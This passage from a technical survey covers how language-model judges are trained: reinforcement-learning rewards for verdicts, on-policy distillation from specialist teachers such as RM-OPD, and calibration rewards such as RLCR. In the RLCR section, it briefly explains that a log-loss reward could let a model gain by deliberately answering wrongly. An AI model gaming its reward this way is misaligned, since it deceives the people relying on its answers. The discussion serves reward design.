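Reinforcement learning can teach a judge to write useful critiques, which supervised training on ratings does not. It needs no example critiques, only the correct verdict for each case. The judge writes a critique and a verdict, a program compares the verdict with the correct one, and training makes critiques that led to correct verdicts more likely.

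Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, use the simplest possible reward. The judge compares two answers, and its verdict earns

$$R = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the verdict matches the label}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the model as it was before this stage keeps the judge from changing too much. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the judge write several critiques of the same case, then subtracts the group's average reward from each critique's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and six of eight verdicts are right, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each critique with a right verdict then scores +0.58, and each with a wrong verdict scores −1.73. Every token in a critique receives the same score.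 Su and colleagues point out that a careful critique and a careless one get the same reward if they reach the same verdict.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, use a more detailed reward. Their judge gives each of two answers a score from 1 to 10, and the reward has four parts:

- **Format:** 1 for a correctly laid out reply, −0.5 if a score is outside the range, and −1 for severe errors.
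- **Order:** 2 if the judge's scores put the answers in the same order as the reference scores, and −1.5 if they do not.
- **Closeness:** 1 if both scores are exact, 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to no more than 2 points, and 0 otherwise.
- **Margin:** 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the judge's scores is at least as large as the reference gap.

Suppose the parent receives two dosage scripts. One uses pounds and has a reference score of 3, and the other is correct and has a reference score of 8.

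| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Margin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 and 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 4 and 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 8 and 4 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The two middle rows are equally close to the reference, but the judge gets a higher reward for exaggerating the difference than for understating it. A confident mistake also gets no larger penalty than a hesitant one, since scores of 10 and 1 would still receive −0.5.

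Neither reward encourages calibrated probabilities. Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability r, and the judge answers "A" with probability p. Under the RM-R1 reward, the expected reward is (2p − 1)(2r − 1). If 60% of raters prefer A, a judge that also answers "A" 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.04, while one that always answers "A" gets 0.2. The reward therefore pushes the judge towards certainty even when raters are almost evenly split, and only the KL penalty counteracts this. A reward based on the Brier score of a stated probability would avoid this problem.

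The method produces accurate judges. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on cases scored by GPT-4, once with their reward and once with ordinary supervised training. On a test set with human labels, the model trained with the reward had an F1 score of 75.05, compared with 67.98 for the supervised model. On a test set labelled by GPT-4, the scores were closer, at 84.73 and 83.06. Removing the closeness and margin parts of the reward lowered the F1 score on the human labels to 70.36. Adding a bonus for longer reasoning also lowered it, to 71.34.

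Chen, Hu and colleagues argue that supervised training helps least where judging requires reasoning, based on a trend across only five categories of question. The RM-R1 results also support this, though not on every test. A 32-billion-parameter model that learned only the correct verdicts scored 65.9% on RMB, compared with 73.0% for the full method, but on RewardBench the scores were close, at 90.9% and 91.4%.

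More data may make up for a simpler training method. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) describes judges trained on 2.5 million examples of five kinds of evaluation, including comparing two answers and checking individual steps of reasoning. The training was supervised and used rejection sampling, in which the model generates judgments and learns only from those that pass a check. The 8-billion-parameter version rivalled larger judges trained by reinforcement learning.

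### One judge for different kinds of question

RM-R1 is also trained on pooled data, which mixes general preferences, including ones about safety, with about 8,000 pairs of code answers and 10,000 mathematics problems. The judge starts each critique by classifying the case as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and applies it. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own solution. A single model thus chooses between different ways of judging, whereas the specialist approach uses routing to make that choice.

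The full method begins with some distillation from stronger general models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than from specialists. These models wrote reasoning for about 8,700 examples, and the judge learned to imitate it before reinforcement learning began. Chen, Li and colleagues measured how much each part contributed to accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
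|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 74.3% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.5% | 81.5% | 89.7% | 94.4% | 89.5% |
| With rubrics and sorting by type | 92.3% | 82.6% | 91.6% | 96.3% | 90.8% |
| With distillation first | 95.3% | 83.1% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 91.4% |

Distillation added only 0.6 points to the average, so a developer could leave it out and lose little on this test. But it also restored most of the accuracy on ordinary chat that the judge had lost through reinforcement learning, and it made training more stable. Without distillation, a smaller model's reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

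*J1* extends pooling by converting questions with and without checkable answers into one format, so that the same reward for correct verdicts works for both. A single 32-billion-parameter judge learned both to rate individual answers and to compare pairs, and it outperformed OpenAI's o3.

### What splitting the data costs

None of these results compares a shared judge with specialists, but defenders of pooling can still argue that splitting the data has a drawback. If a developer divides 80,000 labelled examples equally among eight specialist adapters, each adapter trains on only 10,000 examples, covering a narrower range of cases.

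Using specialists instead of a shared judge may reduce coverage as well as accuracy. Coverage at a 5% risk target is the share of cases a judge can decide by itself while getting no more than 5% of those wrong. It defers the rest, for example to a person. Suppose a shared judge has 25% coverage and the specialists have 10%. Of a thousand answers, the shared judge could decide 250 and the specialists 100, so people would have to check 150 more answers if the specialists were used. High coverage requires a judge's most confident verdicts to be its most reliable ones. If one cut-off applies to all eight specialists, it also requires the same confidence score to indicate the same reliability for each of them.

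An experiment that found such a loss would not by itself show the cause, because splitting the data reduces both the number of examples each specialist sees and their range. Training a shared judge on a random 10,000 of the examples would separate the two effects. If it did as badly as the specialists, the shortage of data would explain the loss, while a much better result would mean that the narrow range of their training data caused it.

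The cause matters because a developer who can generate more labels for every domain could fix a shortage of data, but more examples from its own domain would not teach a specialist what a shared judge learns from the others. A judge distilled from all eight specialists would again see cases from every domain, but it would learn from teachers that had not.

The benefits of specialising can outweigh these costs. Su and colleagues trained three specialists on about 25,000 examples each. On their own domains, the specialists were more accurate on average than a judge trained on all 74,000 examples.

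### Interference between domains

The main objection to pooling is that training on one domain can undo what the judge has learned in another. Su and colleagues explain this with *gradients*. A domain's gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters raises that domain's loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If a pooled judge takes a small step of size η using the maths gradient g_m and the safety gradient g_s with equal weight, the maths loss changes by about

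$$\Delta L_m \approx -\eta\,\bigl(\lVert g_m\rVert^2 + g_m \cdot g_s\bigr)$$

The first term always lowers the loss. The second raises it if the two gradients conflict. In a toy model with two parameters, let g_m be (1, 0) and g_s be (−1.5, 1). Their dot product is −1.5. The maths loss rises by 0.5η and the safety loss falls by 1.75η, so the judge gets worse at maths even though the combined loss falls.

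This shows that interference is possible. The evidence that it happens to judges is indirect and comes from measurements of accuracy. Su and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter judge by reinforcement learning on one, two and then three domains, and averaged its accuracy over four test sets in each.

| Training data | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 83.87% | 68.57% | 56.25% |
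| Maths and code | 84.71% | 70.50% | 55.73% |
| Maths, code and safety | 81.76% | 71.75% | 75.15% |

Adding safety data lowered maths accuracy by about 3 points, as the objection predicts. But it raised code accuracy, and adding code data had raised maths accuracy, so training on one domain can also improve accuracy on another. Maths accuracy may have fallen simply because the share of maths examples did. The three datasets are about the same size, so adding the third cuts that share from a half to a third, and the judge trains on fewer maths examples unless training lasts longer.

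The direction of the effect also depends on the test. Adding code data raised the average over the four test sets but lowered maths accuracy on RewardBench from 96.42% to 93.96%, a difference of 11 questions out of 447.

Interference also does not explain the whole gap between pooled judges and specialists. Su and colleagues' maths specialist scored 86.91%, but their pooled method scored 83.87% when trained only on maths data. That 3-point gap arose without data from any other domain, and it is as large as the drop they attribute to safety data.

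The RM-R1 results show a similar sign of interference, with accuracy on ordinary chat falling by 3.3 points during reinforcement learning while accuracy on reasoning rose by 8.1. Chen, Li and colleagues did not train a judge on chat alone, so reinforcement learning itself, rather than interference, could have caused the fall. Measuring the gradients would give stronger evidence, as would adding a domain while keeping the number of maths examples and the amount of training on them fixed. But specialists could be worth training even if interference is weak, because Su and colleagues' distilled judge was more accurate on average than a pooled judge trained from the same model on the same data.

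## The case for training specialists apart and distilling them into one judge

Defenders of the third view want the accuracy of specialists in a single general judge, so they train the specialists separately and then distil them into one model. The operator then doesn't have to choose which specialist should read each new answer, a choice that would be hard for the dosage script because it involves both code and safety.

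Separate training also makes development easier to organise. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out that different teams can train their specialists at the same time, each with its own reward and settings. If one run fails, only that specialist has to start again, whereas a failure in pooled training means restarting every domain. Developers who retrain one specialist still have to distil the general judge again, which removes part of this advantage.

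### How on-policy distillation works

In reinforcement learning, a *policy* is a model that chooses actions, such as which token to write next. Training is *on-policy* if it uses text written by the current version of the model. In *On-Policy Distillation*, a post for the AI company Thinking Machines, Lu (2025) compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, because the player learns who won but not which moves decided the game. Distillation on the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a coach grade every move the novice plays.

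For a judge, one round of training has five steps:

1. The student reads a case and writes a critique and a verdict.
2. The teacher reads the case and the student's text. It writes nothing, but returns the probability it would have given each of the student's tokens at that point.
3. A program compares each of these probabilities with the student's own.
4. An update makes the student more likely to write tokens that the teacher rated higher than the student did, and less likely to write tokens that the teacher rated lower.
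5. The updated student writes new text, and the cycle repeats.

Scoring a text is much faster than writing one because the teacher processes the whole text in one pass. Ma and colleagues ran their teachers as separate services that scored finished texts while the student was still writing others, and the scoring added almost no time.

Let c_t be the case together with everything the student has written before token t. As before, p is the student's probability and q the teacher's. The training loss is the reverse KL at each position, averaged over the student's text y:

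$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\;\sum_{v}\,p(v\mid c_t)\,\ln\frac{p(v\mid c_t)}{q(v\mid c_t)}\right]$$

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them. In practice, the teacher needs to return only one number per position. To see why, hold c_t fixed and differentiate the inner sum with respect to the student's parameters:

$$\nabla\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \;=\; \sum_v \nabla p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} \;+\; \sum_v\nabla p(v)$$

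The last sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Since ∇p = p ∇ln p, the remaining sum is an average over the student's own choices:

$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}\;\nabla\ln p(v)\right]$$

The token the student actually wrote, y_t, is a random draw from p, so it provides an estimate of this average that is right on average. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which reverses the sign. The update therefore raises or lowers the log probability of y_t in proportion to

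$$a_t = \ln q(y_t\mid c_t) - \ln p(y_t\mid c_t)$$

This has the same form as a reinforcement learning update, with a_t in place of the reward-based score. Developers can therefore keep their existing software and change only how it calculates that score.

Suppose the student's critique of the dosage script contains the words "units look fine", and each word is one token.

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Signal a_t |
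|---|---|---|---|
| units | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.92 |
| look | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| fine | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |

The update makes the student more likely to mention units, leaves the probability of "look" unchanged and makes "fine" much less likely. A reward for the verdict alone would give all three tokens the same score. If the verdict was wrong, that reward would discourage the student from mentioning units.

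A negative signal on a sampled token doesn't show which token would have been better. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that pushing down the sampled token raises the scores of all the others in proportion to the probabilities the student already gives them. If the student gave "odd" a probability of 0.39 and "wrong" 0.01, the score of "odd" would rise 39 times as much, even if the teacher strongly preferred "wrong". The update is still correct on average over many samples, but the student would rarely sample "wrong", so it would rarely get the signal that teaches it to use that word more often.

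Comparing more of the teacher's probabilities at each position avoids this problem. DeepSeek-V4's developers compared probabilities across the whole vocabulary, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a version that uses fewer resources by comparing the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and treating all the others as one. It also uses forward KL, which penalises an overconfident student more heavily. But one number per position may be enough if the teacher and student are similar. Ma and colleagues got slightly worse results with the teacher's 64 most likely tokens than with the sampled token alone.

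### From one teacher to several

Two papers introduced on-policy distillation of language models in June 2023. In *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) had students with 77 million to 800 million parameters write summaries, translations and arithmetic solutions, which a teacher with about 3 billion parameters scored. On average, the students improved 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as with earlier forms of distillation. The method ignores each token's effect on the text that follows, as the derivation above does by holding c_t fixed.

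*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes that effect. Its signal for a token is the sum of the log ratios from that token to the end of the text. In the example, "units" would get −2.08 instead of +0.92, because "fine" came after it. The sum can discourage an early token that sends a critique in the wrong direction, but it can also penalise a useful one, and it varies more from sample to sample. Ma and colleagues and Su and colleagues both use the simpler signal.

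Lu's post followed in October 2025. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) credits Thinking Machines with reproducing Qwen3's distillation recipe using a fraction of the compute that reinforcement learning requires.

In January 2026, the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) extended the method to several teachers. It describes a 309-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. The developers trained specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, web search and safety, and sent each text the student wrote to the specialist in its area. The student beat its best teacher on eight of twelve tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, its score rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, while the teacher scored 93.9%.

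Distillation did not always work. On a test of web research, the student's score rose only from 42.5% to 45.4%, far below its teacher's 51.7%. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1% to 86.2%. The best teacher for creative writing was the student itself before distillation, so the training damaged a skill it already had.

In their June 2026 paper, Ma and colleagues compared the method with alternatives under controlled conditions. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. On their scale, 0 is the student's accuracy before this training and 1 is the specialists' accuracy.

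| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.94 |
| Pooled reinforcement learning | 0.88 |
| Adding the specialists' parameter changes together | 0.86 |
| Training on text the specialists wrote | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.78 |
| Averaging the specialists' parameters | 0.33 |

Distillation ranked first, but its lead over pooled training is smaller than it looks on this scale. In ordinary accuracy, the lead is 0.2 points in mathematics, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering.

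Distillation saves samples only for developers who already have the specialists. The student came close to the specialists after about 25,000 samples of instruction following and 30,000 of software engineering, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 per domain for pooled training. But each specialist needed about 150,000 to 175,000 samples of its own, so the whole procedure takes at least as many samples as pooled training. Developers who have the specialists can also repeat the procedure. Ma and colleagues used the distilled student as the starting point for new specialists in mathematics and instruction following, then distilled those and raised the score from 0.94 to 0.99.

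Other developers soon adopted the method. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models that use it. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model with seven teachers, six trained by reinforcement learning and one by supervised training. One teacher learned when to decline a question. Its reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.333 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. If we ignore partly correct answers, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right is above about one in three. This encourages the teacher to estimate that chance, but only well enough to tell whether it is above or below one third.

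### How RM-OPD trains a judge

None of these models is primarily a judge. Su and colleagues applied the method to judges in October 2026, using 74,086 pairs of answers labeled for which is better. The pairs are split almost equally among mathematics, code and safety. They started from two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, called Qwen and DeepSeek below.

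Reinforcement learning on one domain at a time produced three specialist judges from each starting model. The reward depended on whether the verdict was correct, with a penalty for bad formatting. The student began from the same starting model, without the specialists' training. At each step it wrote eight critiques for each of 128 cases, and the specialist for the case's domain scored every token. The program limited each signal a_t to between −10 and +10, so that a single token to which the specialist gave almost no probability could not dominate an update.

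The student was trained only on the specialists' probabilities, not on the labels, so developers could in principle distil on unlabelled cases, although Su and colleagues reused the specialists' training cases. The student's prompt also did not specify whether a case concerned mathematics, code or safety, and the finished judge works without that information.

Long mathematics critiques created an imbalance. The batches contained equal numbers of cases from each domain, but mathematics supplied 63.28% of the tokens. Because the loss is an average over tokens, mathematics would have had the most influence on the student. The solution is to multiply each domain's signals by its target share divided by its actual share. With equal targets of one third, the weights are:

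| Domain | Share of tokens | Calculation | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 63.28% | 0.3333 / 0.6328 | 0.53 |
| Code | 21.96% | 0.3333 / 0.2196 | 1.52 |
| Safety | 14.76% | 0.3333 / 0.1476 | 2.26 |

A safety token then counts 4.3 times as much as a mathematics token, based on the overall shares. In training, the program calculates the weights separately for each small batch, and a batch with only one domain gets a weight of 1, so the balance between domains is approximate.

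The teachers also received written criteria that the student did not receive. The code criteria call for listing the task's requirements and tracing both programs on the given examples and on edge cases. The safety criteria state that refusing is not automatically safer, and that a reply can open with a refusal and still give harmful details. A teacher with the code criteria in its prompt would probably give a high probability to a token that begins a worked check of the dosage script, such as calculating the dose for a 44-pound child. The student learns to write such checks without the criteria in its own prompt.

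### Results against pooled training

Su and colleagues tested the judges on 16 sets of cases from eight public benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy, with each set counting equally. The figure for the specialists uses the right specialist for each set.

| Judge | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 66.31% | 63.08% |
| Pooled training | 71.45% | 72.72% |
| Three specialists | 77.41% | 75.11% |
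| Distilled judge | 75.41% | 76.06% |

The distilled judge beat pooled training by 3.96 points with Qwen and 3.34 with DeepSeek. It was ahead in 31 of the 32 comparisons and trailed by 0.29 points in the other. Some of the largest gains come from very small sets. JudgeBench has 163 questions on mathematics and code, but it accounts for over a third of the lead with Qwen. Without it, the lead would still be 2.9 points.

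The advantage appeared only with more than one domain. With DeepSeek and a single mathematics teacher, distillation was only 0.23 points ahead of direct reinforcement learning on mathematics, but it was 2.28 points ahead after code was added. Adding safety then lowered the distilled judge's mathematics score by about 1 point, a third of the pooled judge's drop. These results fit the argument that training specialists separately protects a judge from interference.

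One of the paper's sample cases shows how the critiques differ. Each judge compared two Python functions that should multiply a number's odd digits and return 0 if there are none. One function treats a product of 1 as a sign that it found no odd digits, so it wrongly returns 0 for the number 1. The pooled judge preferred that function because it was shorter. The distilled judge traced the number 1 through the code and found the error. But it also falsely claimed that the function works for 11, so token-by-token training did not make every step of its critique correct.

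These results depend heavily on the reweighting and the criteria. The next table covers the 12 sets that Su and colleagues used for their analysis, all with DeepSeek.

| Judge | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 81.76% | 71.75% | 75.15% | 76.22% |
| Three specialists | 86.91% | 74.05% | 76.38% | 79.11% |
| Distilled judge | 86.02% | 73.85% | 78.60% | 79.49% |
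| Distilled judge without reweighting | 86.11% | 70.42% | 76.13% | 77.55% |

Without reweighting, accuracy fell by 3.43 points on code and 2.48 on safety but barely changed on mathematics. Most of the loss on code came from JudgeBench, where the judge got seven fewer of 73 questions right.

Giving the teachers written criteria improved results in all three domains, most of all in safety, and raised the average score by 1.70 points. The judgments also grew from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens on average, so the finished judge takes about a quarter more compute to run. Longer reasoning alone probably does not explain the gain, since a bonus for length made JudgeLRM less accurate, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the criteria from that of longer reasoning.

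Reweighting and the criteria may together account for the whole advantage over pooled training. The distilled judge averaged 3.27 points more than the pooled judge. Reweighting added 1.94 points and the criteria 1.70, which sum to 3.64. If these effects are additive, distillation with neither would have scored about 75.9%, slightly below pooled training. If they overlap, it would have scored higher, but Su and colleagues did not report a run with neither. They also did not report pooled training with reweighting or with the criteria in its prompt. Those runs would show how much of the gain comes from distilling specialists.

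Results outside the three training domains are mixed. On ordinary chat, the distilled judge scored 60.98%, compared with 58.14% for pooled training and 59.43% for the untrained model. On a harder test of creative writing, in which the judge has to prefer the best answer to every alternative, it beat pooled training by 5.30 points. But on single pairs of creative texts, pooled training scored higher, with 67.72% to the distilled judge's 64.96%. No specialist had trained on creative writing, so neither creative-writing result is much evidence of how well distillation passes on a specialist's skill.

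### Whether the student surpasses its teachers

Su and colleagues describe a "teacher-surpassing" effect. With DeepSeek, the distilled judge averaged 0.95 points higher than the specialists over all 16 sets, but with Qwen it averaged 2 points lower and trailed on seven of the eight benchmarks. The paper's main comparison covers four benchmarks with each of the two starting models, and the specialists' averages were higher in seven of those eight cases, though sometimes by a tenth of a point or less.

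The cases where the student wins are mostly in safety, as the next table shows.

| Safety test | Qwen specialist | Qwen distilled | DeepSeek specialist | DeepSeek distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 96.1% | 96.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 93.9% | 83.9% | 84.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | 84.7% | 84.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.9% | 72.1% | 67.3% | 68.1% |
| RMB (pairs) | 79.0% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 72.2% |
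| RMB (best of several) | 65.2% | 56.0% | 46.9% | 54.3% |

DeepSeek's student model beat its safety teacher on all six tests, by 6 points or more on three of them. One possible reason is that judging safety benefits from skills the student learned from the mathematics and code teachers, such as checking a claim before accepting it.

A simpler explanation is that the specialists had the written criteria in their prompts when they scored the student's text, but not when they were tested. The student therefore learned from specialists that had more information in their prompts than the ones in the table. Without the criteria, the student's average on the 12 sets would have been 77.79%, below the specialists' 79.11%. Testing the specialists with the criteria in their prompts would show whether the student really surpasses them.

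Distillation lowered Qwen's scores on RMB's safety pairs and on the harder version, where the untrained model had scored 78.4% and 61.5%. Pooled training lowered them further, to 72.2% and 53.0%, while the safety specialist stayed slightly above the untrained model. Training on safety alone therefore did not cause the decline. Something about combining the domains probably did, and distillation reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

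The distilled judges do well for their size. They averaged 75.41% and 76.06% on the same 16 sets, while RISE-Judge, the best of seven existing 7-billion-parameter judges, averaged 74.12%. The existing judges were trained on different data, so this comparison is weaker evidence for the method than the comparison with pooled training. Su and colleagues did not test larger models and say the gains may not carry over to them.

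### How these teachers differ from small calibrated classifiers

The RM-OPD paper, including its appendices, reports no ECE, Brier score or other measure of calibration. The specialists' reward, like the RM-R1 reward, favours certainty even on close cases, and the student then learned to match the specialists' probabilities, including any overconfidence. The verdict is only a few tokens of a judgment that averages more than 4,000, so nearly all of the training signal concerns the critique.

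The teachers are also far larger than the classifiers in the proposal, each with about 33 times as many parameters as BERT-as-a-Judge. They judge answers only in pairs, and a judge that only picks the better of two dosage scripts would not reveal if both were dangerous.

RM-OPD also depends on a close match between teacher and student. Both start from the same model, split text into the same tokens and write judgments in the same format. Shared origins can matter more than the teacher's ability. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger model that had a different origin, the student became worse at mathematics than it was before distillation.

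A small classifier cannot replace these teachers in the training loss. Calculating a_t for the word "fine" requires the teacher's probability that "fine" comes after "units look". A safety classifier can give the dosage answer a 0.93 probability of being unsafe, but it does not give a probability for the next word of a critique.

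## How a classifier can teach a model that writes text

A classifier outputs a single probability, which can serve as a target for the student's verdict but not for the words of the critique before it. Developers can work around this in four ways.

| Method | What the classifier supplies | What the student learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict matching | A target for the verdict's probability | One position in the text |
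| Reward | A score for the finished text | One number shared by all tokens |
| Informed teacher | A line in a language model's prompt | That model's probability for each token |
| Language-model specialist | Nothing, because the specialist replaces it | The specialist's probability for each token |

### Matching the verdict

The most direct method trains only the verdict. The student writes a critique z and then gives "unsafe" a probability p_z. If the classifier's probability for the case is q, the forward KL loss, averaged over the student's critiques, is

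$$L_{\text{verdict}} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\,q\ln\frac{q}{p_z} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p_z}\right]$$

The classifier and the language model need the same labels but can have different vocabularies. *Heirloom* (2026) describes distillation between language models that split text into different tokens. The teacher gives each film a probability for each of 15 tags, and the student learns to match those probabilities. When a label is several tokens long, its probability can be calculated as in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which multiplies the probabilities of the label's tokens and divides the product by the total for all labels. For example, suppose the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", and a judge gives "un" a probability of 0.5 and then "safe" 0.9. The product for "unsafe" is 0.45. If the judge gives "safe" 0.30 as a first token, the probability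 of "unsafe" is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30), or 0.60.

Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, trained judges in a similar way, with reference scores in place of a classifier. Their judges write a critique and then a score from 1 to 5. The loss has one part for the score and one for the text:

$$\text{loss} = \Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k - y\Bigr)^2 - \ln p(z, y)$$

Here y is the reference score and p_k is the judge's probability for score k after its critique. The scores of a 7-billion-parameter judge had an average correlation of 0.65 with the reference scores on four test sets. Training the same model with log loss alone gave 0.56, and training it with squared error but no critiques gave 0.62, so squared error helped more than the critiques did.

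A target probability such as 0.60 is hard for a judge to reach after it writes a critique, because by then its verdict is often nearly certain. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o choose between two answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its verdict was 0.065 when it answered immediately and 0.002 when it wrote a brief explanation first. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) offers the explanation that the verdict token only repeats a conclusion already present in the reasoning. A judge that is 60% sure would have to write an undecided critique, and a loss on the verdict alone does little to teach it to do so.

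### Two critiques and one probability

Suppose a safety classifier gives the dosage answer a 0.60 probability of being unsafe. Half of the student's critiques mention the missing conversion from pounds and end with a probability of 0.95. The other half don't mention it and end with 0.25. The student's average matches the classifier's 0.60, but the verdict loss is 0.56 for critiques that mention the error and 0.27 for those that don't. The loss reaches zero only if every critique ends with 0.60, so training pushes the student to give the same probability regardless of what its critique says.

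This happens whenever critiques lead to different probabilities. The average loss over the critiques is then higher than the loss of their average probability. Research on training models to reason uses the same inequality for the log probability of a correct answer. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that the two sides are equal if every chain of reasoning gives the answer the same probability, and *RLP* (2025) gives the example of a model that ignores its reasoning.

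One solution is to have the student write K critiques and match only their average to the classifier:

$$L_{\text{average}} = \text{KL}\Bigl(q\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_{z_k}\Bigr)$$

This loss is already zero in the example, so it doesn't change the difference between the critiques. But it would also be zero if that difference made no sense, with the judge ending at 0.25 after finding the fault and at 0.95 after missing it, because the average would be the same. Matching the average can also hold back a student that becomes better than the classifier. If 80% of its critiques found the fault, its average would rise to 0.81, and the loss would push it back towards 0.60 even though the script is unsafe.

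Scoring each critique against the true label avoids both problems. The script is unsafe, so the label is 1. The Brier penalty is 0.0025 for the critique that ends with a probability of 0.95 and 0.5625 for the one that ends with 0.25. If the penalty serves as a negative reward, training makes the model more likely to write critiques that find the fault.

Scoring verdicts against the true labels also rewards a judge, over many cases, for using its critiques. For example, a classifier might rate 1,000 answers at 0.60, of which 600 are unsafe. The judge's critiques might report a fault in 500 of these answers, of which 475 are unsafe, while 125 of the other 500 are unsafe. Verdicts of 0.95 for the first group and 0.25 for the second are calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.12. Giving every answer 0.60 is also calibrated, but has a worse Brier score of 0.24.

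### RLCR's reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied this kind of scoring to models that answer questions. The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and states a confidence s. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (s-y)^2$$

In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), an answer with a chance r of being right and a stated confidence s earns an average reward of r² − (s − r)². The second term is zero only when s equals r, so the model gains by being calibrated. The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model does not gain by choosing a worse answer that it can be surer about.

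The log loss could not replace the Brier term here, because the model could then do better by answering wrongly on purpose. A guess with an even chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.5, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that the model knows to be wrong, stated with a confidence of 0, would earn 0. Under RLCR the guess earns 0.25 and the wrong answer still earns 0. A judge that rates answers from 0 to 9 could exploit the log loss in this way, but a judge with only two verdicts could not, because if it knows which verdict is wrong, it also knows which is right. The danger may be small in practice. Damani and colleagues also tried rewards that allow such gaming, but *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that they showed no concrete evidence of it on real datasets.

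Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They compared it with a model rewarded only for correct answers, and with a separate classifier of the same size trained to grade that model's answers.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | ECE on six other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
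| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, graded by a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A model that writes text can be about as well calibrated as a dedicated classifier. On mathematics, both had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had a better Brier score, 0.15 against the RLCR model's 0.17. The written analysis also contributed to calibration. When the RLCR model skipped it, its ECE on the original task rose from 0.03 to 0.09.

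Two critiques may rarely end as far apart as 0.95 and 0.25. When the RLCR model analysed the same answer several times, its confidence usually varied little, and averaging the confidence values improved the Brier score only modestly. But that model was assessing its own answers to short questions. Critiques of a long program might differ more, because each may trace a different part of the code.

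RLCR has a weakness that verdict matching lacks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that on-policy training learns only from the confidences the model states. If a judge always writes "0.95", it never learns that "0.60" would have received a higher reward. This problem applies to confidences written as text. When the probability comes from the verdict token, training can adjust it directly, as Chiang and colleagues do with their scores.

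### A test with a linear classifier

The closest published test of verdict matching concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models answer trivia questions and state a confidence. They trained a linear classifier that used a model's internal activations just before it answered to predict whether the answer would be right. Then they replaced the confidences in the model's own texts with the classifier's probabilities, and trained an earlier version of the model on 10,000 of the edited texts.

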